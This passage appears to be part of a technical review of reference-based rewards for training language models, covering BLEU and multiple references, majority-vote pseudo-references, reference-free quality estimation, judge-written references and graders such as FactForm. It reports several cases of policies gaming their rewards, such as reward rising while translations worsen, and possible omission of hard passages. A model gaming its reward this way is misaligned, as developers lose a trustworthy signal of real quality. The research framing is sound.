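The policy finished an average of 1.8 points above Llama, which wrote its references, even though its BLEU reward never exceeded what a copy of the reference would have earned. It beat Llama on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v2, where the two had started almost level. On the other two benchmarks, it started far behind and finished one point below Llama.

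On two benchmarks, the policy scored just below the model that wrote its references, as it would if the references capped its quality. If they did, references by better models should have let it score higher. Chang and colleagues also trained the same policy on references by four much stronger models.

| Author of the references | Arena-Hard v1 | WildBench | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
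| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| o4-mini | 25.1 | 62.6 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.8 | 63.8 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.1 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 61.8 | 34.6 |

Claude's references raised the average by only half a point over Llama's, and DeepSeek's lowered it. Something other than reference quality was limiting the policy, such as its own ability, the small number of instructions or how little BLEU measures of what makes an answer good. The policy trained with Gemini's references scored about the same as before training, perhaps because the references were too long. In a separate test of 900 chatbot prompts, Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and in training the policy could write at most 512 tokens.

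This is weak evidence that a policy can surpass its references. It comes from one run, the margin is small, and a benchmark score is an average over tasks that the references didn't cover. Qwen may already have been the better model in some areas, with the training only teaching it to follow instructions. But that would also let a policy surpass its references, because a mediocre reference can be enough to bring out abilities the policy gained in earlier training.

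### More accurate or more natural

So far, "better than the reference" has meant a higher score on a single scale. But Flamich and colleagues proved that translation has a tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness, so a policy can be better than the reference on one and worse on the other.

Their measure of naturalness is the distance, with a minus sign, between the distribution of the system's translations and the distribution of ordinary text in the target language. A perfectly natural system has a naturalness of 0, and no reader could tell a collection of its translations from text that people had originally written in that language. The best accuracy available at a given naturalness is

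A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

A system that ignored the source and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural but useless for translation. The most accurate system would be perfectly natural only if its translations had exactly the same distribution as ordinary German. Flamich and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because the translations depend on what people write in the source language and ordinary German does not.

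The shape of the curve follows from mixing systems. Suppose one system has an accuracy of 90 and a naturalness of −4, and another has 80 and −1. A third system tosses a coin for each sentence to choose which of the two to use, so its accuracy is 85. Its naturalness is at least −2.5 because, for the usual measures of distance, mixing two distributions never gives a distance greater than the average of their distances. The best system with that naturalness must be at least as accurate as this mixture, so the curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Each further gain in accuracy therefore requires giving up at least as much naturalness as the previous gain of the same size.

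To see the curve in practice, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate each sentence of WMT's 2024 English-to-German test 1,024 times. They then picked the translations that scored best under different weightings of accuracy (chrF or COMET) and naturalness, which they estimated from the probability another language model gave to the German text. The results had the predicted shape. In one test sentence, the speaker talks about a wish to fly that goes back to childhood. The German version that COMET scored higher was fully accurate but less fluent than a looser one.

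Human ratings of the systems in that competition showed a similar pattern. The more accurate systems were also more fluent among the weaker ones but tended to be less fluent among the best, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. A reward for accuracy would therefore improve both accuracy and fluency early in training, then start to reduce fluency as accuracy kept rising.

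A policy near this limit can be more accurate than the reference but less fluent. Two systems were in the English-to-Russian evaluation by professional translators described earlier. They were better than the reference by the standards of a contract, where accuracy matters more, but probably not by those of a novel, where fluency matters more.

Naturalness is also hard to reward, because it is a property of the whole body of output and a reward scores one answer at a time. Chang and colleagues found an example outside translation. After training with BLEU, 27% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 52% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Any one of these answers reads normally, but a person who saw a hundred of them would notice the repetition. The references did not cause it, since the larger and smaller models trained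 with a reward model began 35% and 71% of their answers with "Sure!"

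## Scoring against several references

If a task's reference doesn't cover all the valid answers, a developer can collect more references. This raises the scores of many valid answers, but it can raise the scores of false answers just as much.

Suppose the news summary now has two references. The original is "The company cut 300 jobs in March after sales fell", and the added one is "After sales fell, the firm laid off 300 workers in March." BLEU counts a word or pair as a match if it occurs in either reference, and it bases the brevity penalty on the reference closer in length to the answer. The table gives the scores of three answers, again based on single words and pairs.

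| Answer | References | Matching words | Matching pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase ("the firm laid off 300 people") | Original only | 7 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 0.44 |
| | Both | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| False copy of the original ("cut 500 jobs") | Original only | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0.84 |
| | Both | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0.84 |
| False copy of the added reference ("laid off 500 workers") | Original only | 6 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 0.40 |
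| | Both | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |

With both references, the paraphrase now scores 0.01 higher than the false copy of the original. But the score of the false copy of the added reference rises by the same amount as the paraphrase's. BLEU treats "500" in place of "300" the same as "people" in place of "workers", because each leaves one word and two word pairs unmatched. Adding references improves coverage, but it doesn't help BLEU detect a false statement.

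### Ways to combine references

Pooling is one of four common methods. A developer can also score the answer against each reference separately, then either keep the best score, as BERTScore does, or average the scores. The fourth method is to have people rate the references beforehand and use only the best-rated one for each task.

The methods differ even when every reference is right. This table adds a sentence that mixes the two references: "After sales fell, the company cut 300 jobs in March."

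| Answer | Pooled | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Mixture of the two references | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| False copy of the original | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Pooling gives the mixture a perfect score even though the mixture isn't one of the references. Averaging lowers the score of a copy of the original reference by 0.28 because the copy doesn't resemble the added reference.

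The choice matters more when a reference is wrong. Suppose an answer checker has three references for the number of jobs, two with the correct figure of 300 and one with 500. Under best match, 300 and 500 both earn 1, so a single false reference gives a false answer the full reward. Under the average, 300 earns 2/3 and 500 earns 1/3. If half the answers in a GRPO group are 300 and half are 500, the mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 for 300 and −1 for 500, the same as with an error-free key. Under best match, all the advantages would be 0.

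Averaging works less well when several answers are valid. Suppose two translators write "It's pouring", one writes "It is raining heavily", and the reward requires an exact match. The average again gives the first translation 2/3 and the second 1/3, so GRPO penalizes the second as it penalized the wrong number, even though both translations are good. An average can't distinguish an unusual valid answer from an error. It therefore makes sense to use averaging for questions with one valid answer and best match for tasks with several, as long as the references are reliable.

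Keeping only the best-rated reference removes a false one if the raters notice the error, but it loses the extra coverage of several references. In the 2020 study of German references, Freitag and colleagues had people rate two standard translations, which averaged 85.3 and 86.7 out of 100. Taking the better-rated one for each sentence gave a set that averaged 92.8. Part of this gain is automatic, because the study used the same ratings to choose the translations and to score the set.

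### Two translations in the same style

Freitag and colleagues also tested whether more references make BLEU agree better with people. They compared BLEU's rankings of the 22 English-to-German systems at WMT 2019 with people's rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| References for BLEU | Kendall's τ |
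|---|---|
| Standard translation | 0.72 |
| Second standard translation | 0.76 |
| Both, pooled | 0.75 |
| Better-rated of the two for each sentence | 0.78 |
| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 0.79 |
| Paraphrases of both translations, pooled | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.75 |

Pooling two standard translations did no better than using the second one alone, and one heavily paraphrased reference did better than either. The difference between a τ of 0.72 and 0.79 amounts to only about eight of the 231 pairs of systems. But the difference was larger on the previous year's test set, where paraphrasing the reference raised τ from 0.75 to 0.91.

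The likely reason is that both translators used the phrase-by-phrase style described earlier. Freitag and colleagues measured how far the words in each reference had moved from the English order. The average distance was 5.2 and 5.3 for the two standard translations, and 6.4 and 6.9 for the paraphrases. A second standard translation therefore mostly adds matches for systems that already follow the English closely.

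Adding paraphrases to the pool doesn't cancel this bias. Most word sequences that match a paraphrase already match the standard translation, so the pooled score hardly changes. To get the benefit of paraphrases, a developer has to replace the standard translation with them.

Diversity also took some effort to obtain. In a trial with 100 sentences, linguists who were simply asked to paraphrase made only minor changes. The linguists rewrote more heavily only after Freitag and colleagues changed the instructions. They recommend a single paraphrased reference, because choosing the better of two paraphrases costs more than twice as much and improves only some metrics, and only slightly.

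### More references or better ones

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, got a more favorable result for multiple references. They used four Czech translations of English news, two by ordinary translation companies, one by a higher-quality company and one by translation scholars. They measured how well six metrics ordered different translations of the same sentence, which is closer to what GRPO needs than a ranking of whole systems. The table gives Kendall's τ for BLEU, the learned metric COMET22 and the average of all six.

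| References | BLEU | COMET22 | All six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company A | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary company B | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 |
| Higher-quality company | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| All four, average | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.166 |
| All four, best match | 0.137 | 0.192 | 0.165 |

Using all four references helped BLEU most. COMET22 gained very little from the average, and with best match it did slightly worse than with company B's translation alone. This would make sense if a learned metric already accepts different wordings. The overall gain, from 0.154 to 0.166, raises the share of pairs judged correctly only from about 57.7% to 58.3%. Averaging two references, from company B and the higher-quality company, also reached 0.166. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that included edited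 versions, the gains leveled off after about seven references.

The scholars' translation was the best by human standards and, by the researchers' estimates, cost three times as much as an ordinary one, but it wasn't the best reference. The scholars had restructured sentences to make the Czech more natural, which left fewer matches with machine output. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", the same machine translation got BLEU scores ranging from 10 against the best human translation to 100 against another reference.

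This seems to contradict the German study, in which restructured references helped. The difference may come from scoring whole systems rather than single sentences. A freely worded reference matches so little of any one sentence that the sentence's score is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over the roughly 2,000 sentences in a system's score. A reward has to score each answer separately, so heavy paraphrasing may work less well in training than it did for ranking systems.

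Editing was a cheaper way to improve a reference. After professional translators edited company A's translation, it did as well as the higher-quality company's (0.154). For a developer who can spend two or three times the price of the cheapest set of references, Zouhar and Bojar recommend buying better references for some sentences before buying a second one for every sentence. With a larger budget, several references per sentence become more worthwhile. These results come from a small dataset in one language pair.

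More references may stop helping as the answers improve. *References Matter* (2025) compares scores for individual summaries with human ratings. For 16 systems built before large language models, agreement rose with the number of references. For summaries by four language models, which people typically rated above the human-written ones, agreement stayed flat or fell slightly. With best match, ROUGE needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. Averaging across references made ROUGE's rankings more consistent.

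### References from several models

Language models make extra references cheap. Chang and colleagues paid $352.48 for answers from four models to 50,000 instructions, or about 0.7 cents per instruction. Claude's answers cost $237, and Gemini's were free.

In the paper's test on pairs of chatbot responses, BLEU with pooled references from five models agreed with users' preferences in 74.2% of pairs, close to the 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The paper gives two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the main text. Its tables don't show which is right, but both are higher than BLEU's.

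The number of references may not explain all of the improvement. Chang and colleagues started with Gemini, whose references alone gave 69.5%, and then added DeepSeek, o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max. Each step therefore changed the quality of the references as well as their number. A single strong reference already gave over 72%, so the other four added at most about two points.

These references probably differed more from each other than two professional translations of the same sentence do, because an open-ended instruction allows different content, formats and lengths. BLEU scores depend partly on length, and references of several lengths make it more likely that one is close to the answer's length. This could be why pooling helped here but not in the German study.

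Chang and colleagues found no clear advantage to pooling references in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest instructions with five pooled references: the original dataset's and those by o4-mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. The model averaged 44.2 on the four benchmarks, compared with 45.3 with the dataset's references alone. But it did better than with any of the other four sets alone, and the five single-reference runs averaged 41.3. Pooling may therefore be a reasonable precaution for a developer who doesn't know which references are best, since one poor set, like Gemini's, does less damage.

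Jiang and colleagues also gained little from using several references. Their keyword reward can match a different one of three references on each key point. With it, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks, compared with 30.7 with a single reference, and most of the difference came from IFEval. Preparing the data cost only $21.36 in API calls.

The 300-jobs example suggests why a keyword reward might gain only a little from an added reference. If that reference supplies the keywords "laid off", "300", "workers" and "March", the paraphrase's score rises from 0.75 to 0.88, which only matches the score of the false copy of the original.

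### References sampled from the model

A developer with no references can sample several answers from a model and compare each one with the others. The samples then act as pseudo-references. Translation researchers use this idea in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the answer that agrees best with the rest:

score(y) = [u(y, r₁) + u(y, r₂) + … + u(y, r_M)] / M

Here r₁ to r_M are the pseudo-references and u is any metric that compares two texts. This is the averaging method from earlier in the section, so it favors what most samples have in common. If 60 of 64 sampled summaries give the number of jobs as 300 and four give it as 500, a summary with 300 will normally score higher, even if 300 is wrong.

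Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues tested this on news summaries in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026). For each article, they generated 16 candidate summaries and compared them with 64 pseudo-references, using a metric that checks whether one text supports or contradicts another. They combined this consensus score with a score from FENICE, a program that checks a summary against the article. The table shows how factual the chosen summaries were according to FIZZ, a separate checker. The columns compare two ways of generating the candidates.

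| How the summary was chosen | Random sampling | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary output | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| Consensus only | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| 75% consensus, 25% check against the article | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Check against the article only | 55.8 | 68.9 |

Consensus helped with random sampling, where isolated errors are common, but made the summaries worse with beam search. Checking against the article alone did best in both columns, though the comparison favors it somewhat because FIZZ and FENICE work in a similar way. Human raters preferred the combined method's summaries to those of other systems. Soetedjo and colleagues also warn that this kind of selection can exploit weaknesses in whichever metric it uses.

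When answers are short, u can be 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is then its share of the samples, so the most common answer scores highest. Using that answer as the key gives a majority-vote reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that this reward reinforces agreement whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

*SERPO* (2026) describes a similar method for open-ended answers as a baseline for its own. A model lists the claims in 16 sampled answers, and claims that appear in at least eight of them form the consensus. Each answer's reward is the share of consensus claims it contains. This gives no reward for a detail invented in one answer, but also none for a true detail that only five answers mention.

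Majority-vote rewards work better than their error rate suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies them to the same model. With typical batch sizes, a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong answer key for one question therefore has little effect unless the errors on other questions push the model in the same direction.

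Random errors don't do this. Reversing 30% of rewards at random gives a J of 0.4, by the measure used earlier for answer checkers, so training is slower but still favors right answers. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the update kept its direction when up to 30% of rewards were reversed at random, but not when they reversed the same share systematically, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

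Errors in majority votes behaved more like the random errors. In one model's first batch of 256 questions, the most common answer was wrong for 76. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions. They expect the method to fail when errors follow a pattern, such as a widespread misconception.

Their finding concerns single updates, and small differences can build up over a full run. When Wilson and colleagues tested the most common answers to new questions, training with correct answers still finished ahead. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses a gap between the average majority-vote reward and the average true reward as a sign of reward hacking. A developer can watch for this gap during training, but only with some questions that have trustworthy reference answers.

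## Scoring without a reference, or with the reference as evidence

Since references can be incomplete or wrong, a developer might prefer to score answers without them. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, or QE. The metric reads only the source and the translation, and predicts the rating that a person would give:

reward = f(source, translation)

CometKiwi is a network of this kind, trained on human ratings. A prompted language model can do the same job. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a judge instructed to read one source and two translations and pick the more accurate translation, ignoring order and length.

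A reward model learns from such choices. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model's scores, r, until this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses r as the reward.

Removing the reference removes the direct cause of all three suspected faults, because the judge has no reference wording to match, no reference errors to repeat and no reference quality to treat as the upper limit. In the 300-jobs example, a judge that has the article can give the paraphrase full marks and reject the copy with 500 jobs. But the judge now has to find the facts itself, and any weakness it has affects every task where the same difficulty comes up.

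### How much references still help

Lavie and colleagues conclude in the title of their WMT report that "References Still Help". Their main evidence is that the three best segment-level entries in 2025 were simple metrics that compare a translation with the reference: YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare words by meaning. Learned metrics had done better in earlier years, and the organizers could not fully explain the change. At the system level, GPT-4.1 without a reference tied for first place with TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model that can use one.

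The fairest way to test the effect of a reference is to run the same method with and without it. The table includes two such pairs, plus a looser comparison between COMET22 and CometKiwi, whose networks are similar but not identical. The middle column excludes translation systems that their developers had probably tuned on a metric.

| Metric | Reference? | System level, all systems | System level, untuned systems | Segment level |
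|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.533 |

The version with a reference did better in every pair, but usually not by much. TASER's gain at the segment level may not come from the reference. TASER-Ref beat the reference-free version, 0.528 to 0.493, on two language pairs that had no references, English to Italian and English to Maasai. Something else about the two versions must differ, such as the prompt.

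Giving MetricX-25 the reference improved its system-level performance by 0.046 with all the translation systems included, but by only 0.002 without the tuned ones. This suggests that references help most when a system has learned to exploit metrics, as a policy also does in training. However, COMET22 and CometKiwi don't show this pattern, and no one has tested the idea directly.

CometKiwi's 0.526 is close to the 0.5 that random scores would get. A control that used only the source, and so couldn't distinguish between translations, got 0.509. The best reference-free entry at the segment level was GEMBA-v2, which prompts a small version of GPT-4.1. A developer who uses QE therefore has to choose the metric carefully.

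Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs that had excellent references with pairs that had poor ones. With poor references, system-level agreement fell by 0.14 to 0.16 for the five overlap and word-similarity metrics, but by only 0.04 for COMET22. It rose by up to 0.20 for several judges that don't read references, so the languages themselves must have mattered. The pairs with poor references were mostly between widely used languages, where small models judge better. The choice of languages may also explain part of the overlap metrics' fall.

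Some failures affect both kinds of metric. For Serbian, many of the worst translations were in the wrong alphabet. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100, using F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. F1 was 86% for a second human annotator, 73% for Claude 4 and 29% for GEMBA-v2. It was only 17% for chrF, even though chrF had a reference in the right alphabet.

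WMT provides references for only some language pairs in its 2026 competition, so metrics need to work without them. Garland and Berger (2026) describe one low-cost entry in *Pterodactyl*, which was written before the official results. The entry asks GPT-5.4 for a score for each passage, with no reasoning or list of errors. They tested many prompts on earlier WMT data and dropped those that were no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET at separating good translations from bad ones. Among the rest, they favored cheap prompts that still worked if the passing score was slightly wrong.

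They also had to judge translations into Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They tested their prompts on 2,000 passages, half of them intact and half damaged with random omissions, stray words and punctuation errors. This method lets someone build a QE reward for a language they can't read, but not check whether the reward detects the mistakes that real systems make.

### The case for the source

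*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* argues that QE should be the main way to judge accuracy, rather than a fallback for when references are missing. It defines accuracy as preserving the meaning of the source, so a metric that reads only the reference and the translation can measure whether the two agree, but not whether either is accurate.

One of the paper's examples is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the target language forces the translator to choose, the reference will contain one choice, and a metric without the source will count the other as an error. It will also accept a translation that makes the same unjustified choice as the reference.

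A metric that is given the source doesn't necessarily rely on it. The test described earlier, in which COMET's scores changed far more with a mismatched reference than with a mismatched source, also covered two newer metrics. The table shows average scores for the same good translations. Lower scores are better for MetricX-24.

| Inputs | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Right source and reference | 0.85 | 3.2 |
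| Wrong source | 0.44 | 12.5 |
| Wrong reference | 0.24 | 15.6 |

Both metrics clearly use the source, but they are more sensitive to the reference, though for MetricX-24 this greater sensitivity appeared only in translations into English. Out of English, the source and the reference had about equal effects on average. The metric may rely on whichever text is in English, but the experiment can't separate that from other differences between the two directions.

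The paper cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked systems correctly in 89.1% of comparisons when it had the translation and a reference, and in 87.6% when it also had the source. The paper argues that dropping the source for this reason would adapt the evaluation to the judge's weakness in comparing texts across languages. That is a good reason to build better judges, but a developer who has to pick a reward now needs the judge that makes the fewest harmful errors, and a reference can help a judge that reads the source language badly. In the FRANK experiment, where the article and summary were in the same language, adding a reference made the judge worse. The better evidence is probably whichever text the judge can compare more reliably with the answer.

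For metrics that use both texts, the paper recommends making it hard for the reference to override the source. Developers could randomly leave out references while training the metric, or have a judge assess the translation against the source before it reads the reference. The paper presents both as ideas that still need testing.

### The reference hidden in a metric

A reference-free metric may still have something like a reference inside it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make this argument in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. If a metric m can score any output y for a source x, then a program can search for the output it scores highest:

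y\* = the y for which m(x, y) is highest

The metric can therefore generate text as well as score it, and using it to evaluate a system amounts to evaluating one model with another. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that a system can optimize the metric directly when it produces its output, that the metric favors models similar to the one underlying it, and that it can penalize outputs that are better than the one it scores highest, including human ones.

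The first problem is familiar at WMT. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that its automatic scores may favor systems that generate several translations and pick the one a QE metric rates highest. Picking a translation this way is a limited version of the search for y\*.

UvA-MT, an entry in WMT's 2025 metrics competition, is close to the situation Deutsch and colleagues describe. According to Lavie and colleagues, it scored a translation by the average probability a translation model gave its words, and the same model competed as a translation system. UvA-MT's system-level agreement with people was 0.466, slightly worse than chance. The preferences of other metrics are harder to see, and this one result doesn't show how strong they are.

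The argument also implies that there may be a limit to how good a policy trained on m can get, since training moves it toward y\* and no further. But that limit can be well above the quality of what the metric's underlying model would normally write, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. The outputs a metric scores highest may not be the best ones, which would explain why summaries got worse when Stiennon and colleagues selected too heavily for a reward model's score.

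Training with QE can fail in the same way. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a QE metric as the reward in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, and in some runs the reward kept rising while the translations got worse. They concluded that the metric gave high scores to some wrong translations, which training then made more common. To counter this, they added simple rules that detect obvious failures, such as output in the wrong language or of an implausible length, and subtract a penalty from the reward. Such rules catch only the failures that someone has anticipated. Lavie and colleagues also advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

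### References that the judge writes

A translation or summary can be checked against its source, but a question usually comes with nothing to check the answer against. A judge without a reference then depends on its own knowledge, which it doesn't always use. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models judge answers from three weaker ones. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. Even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B recognized only about 60% of wrong answers as wrong on questions they had answered correctly themselves.

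The judge that Kumar and colleagues tested without a reference made the opposite mistake and rejected more than half of the correct answers. They asked it to look for errors, while Lin and colleagues asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The wording of the task may affect whether a reference-free judge is too strict or too lenient.

Lin and colleagues address this by having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This tied its judgments much more closely to its knowledge. The correlation between answering a question correctly and judging another model's answer to it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average, after adjusting for whether the judged answer was right. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging for models that answered more than half the questions correctly. The researchers expect this threshold to differ on other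 tests.

When the judge's own answer is wrong, it can reject a correct answer for not matching. A simple model shows what this would do to a reward. Let g be the probability that the judge's answer is right, and let m be the probability that a wrong answer from the policy matches a wrong answer from the judge. If the judge follows its reference strictly, and its errors are independent of whether the policy is right, it rejects a share 1 − g of correct answers and accepts a share (1 − g) × m of wrong ones. Youden's index, the measure used earlier for answer checkers, is then

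J = g − (1 − g) × m

With g = 0.8 and m = 0.25, J averages 0.75, which is good enough for training. But J is 1 on questions the judge gets right and −0.25 on questions it gets wrong, because there no correct answer earns a reward and a quarter of the wrong ones do. On the questions it gets wrong, the judge's answer has the same effect as a misprint in an answer key, and training teaches the policy to make the judge's mistake. If the judge and the policy come from the same family of models, m is likely to be higher.

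A self-written reference therefore helps the judge apply its existing knowledge but can't add to that knowledge, as Krumdick and colleagues also found with GPT-4o.

*RevisEval* (2024) has a language model revise the answer being judged, then uses the revised text as the reference for that answer alone. The reference resembles the answer wherever the answer needed no change, which removes most of the penalty for unusual wording.

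Suppose a reviser with access to the article corrects the two summaries from the 300-jobs example. It leaves the paraphrase unchanged, so the paraphrase's BLEU score rises from 0.44 with the original reference to 1.0. In the false copy it changes 500 to 300, and the false copy still scores 0.84 against the corrected text. BLEU now ranks the two summaries correctly, although it understates how serious the error is. But if the reviser misses the wrong number, the false copy also scores 1.0. A policy trained on this reward could learn to make mistakes that the reviser misses, and it would gain nothing from improving an already acceptable answer.

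### Counting errors

Some tasks have many good answers but only a few ways to go wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu et al., 2026) argues that for these tasks, a judge should list an answer's errors instead of comparing it with an ideal answer. The paper tests this on virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph of a person to show them wearing a different garment. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but a sleeve of the wrong length is a clear mistake.

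In translation, MQM already works like this. WMT's 2026 rules convert a list of errors into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation without errors scores 100 however it is worded. A policy trained on this score could learn to leave out difficult passages to avoid mistranslating them. WMT asks entrants to report omissions separately, since there is no text in the translation to mark, and a reward would need to penalize them too.

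The obvious version of error counting failed in training. The judge listed the errors in each image and labeled them minor or major, and a formula turned the weighted total into a reward. But the lists were inconsistent. Ikezogwo and colleagues report that a judge could find no errors in one image and seventeen in a nearly identical one. These random differences entered the reward, and the policy soon got worse.

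In the version that worked, the judge counts errors without listing them all and scores each of five aspects from 0 to 1, including realism and "color and pattern". The reward is the average of the five scores, which the program rescales within each group to limit the effect of extreme scores. The table shows the average weighted number of errors after training with different rewards, so lower is better. The columns separate garments photographed alone from garments worn by another person.

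| Reward | Garment alone | Garment worn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Weighted criteria | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| A single overall rating | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Error counting did best, but only slightly better than a single rating. The comparison with criteria is less informative than it looks, because a model wrote the criteria without a reference, and Gunjal and colleagues had found that references make criteria more useful. The test may also favor error counting, since it counts errors too. Ikezogwo and colleagues checked the test against people's rankings for 25 sets of images. Its top choice matched the annotators' in 60% of sets, compared with 30% for the other two scoring methods. They have not yet run a large human comparison of the trained models.

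### Trusting a match and checking a mismatch

References can still be enough to judge many answers to short factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers that people had checked against the facts. A judge that compared the answers with lists of accepted references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. An answer that matches a reference is therefore probably right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

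Feng and colleagues came to this through the problem of choosing between ways to adjust a model's stated confidence, rather than through training. Developers often make these adjustments so that the confidence a model states in an answer is more accurate. They compare adjustments using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

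Suppose a model is 100% confident in a correct answer, and an adjustment lowers this to 72%. The original figure has a squared gap of 0 and the adjusted one 0.08, so the original is better. If the answer doesn't match the reference and a program marks it wrong, the gaps become 1 and 0.52, and the adjustment looks better. In general, an error in grading one answer shifts the comparison between confidence rules a and b by

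−2 × (confidence under a − confidence under b) × (grade − truth)

A positive shift favors b and a negative one favors a. Grading errors matter only where the two rules disagree, and errors in the same direction add up.

This happened in a pilot study with 141 answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error favored lower confidence. The chosen adjustments scored 0.239 better than the model's original confidence when judged by exact matching, but 0.103 worse when judged by people. If a developer showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustments would hide 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the loss was only 0.017 and not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

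The grader they built, FactForm, gives full credit for a match with a reference and looks for other evidence only when there isn't one. Beforehand, a language model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer can't influence what it finds, and writes a short note of the relevant facts. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns its entries into a score:

- If the answer matches a reference, it scores 1.
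- If it doesn't, it scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the question and the answer differs from the references, the score depends on the judge's own knowledge: 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. Answers that are only vaguer than a reference or incomplete get 0.85 or 0.6.
- If the answer makes a false statement about the very thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25, even if the answer matches a reference.

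The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

Feng and colleagues fixed the design and then tested it on 998 new answers. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them, including every answer on which FactForm and the reference-based judges disagreed. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 998. The last column of the table gives J.

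| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.17 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.66 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.77 |
| Judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.78 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.85 |

FactForm's advantage came from correct answers that the references had missed. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct, while 4% of those marked right were factually wrong. On answers the labels marked right, the judge with only two verdicts was more accurate than FactForm, so the extra search may not be worthwhile when references are complete and up to date. Much of the gain also came from the form itself, since J was still about 0.83 without the retrieved facts.

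Nobody has yet trained a policy with this grader. Its higher J suggests a stronger training signal, but it gave wrong answers nearly three times as much credit as the two-verdict judge did. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false acceptances were the more damaging error. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as a reference-based judge (0.34 cents against 0.08), although a whole GRPO group can share one note. A policy might also learn to write answers that a loosely worded note seems to support.

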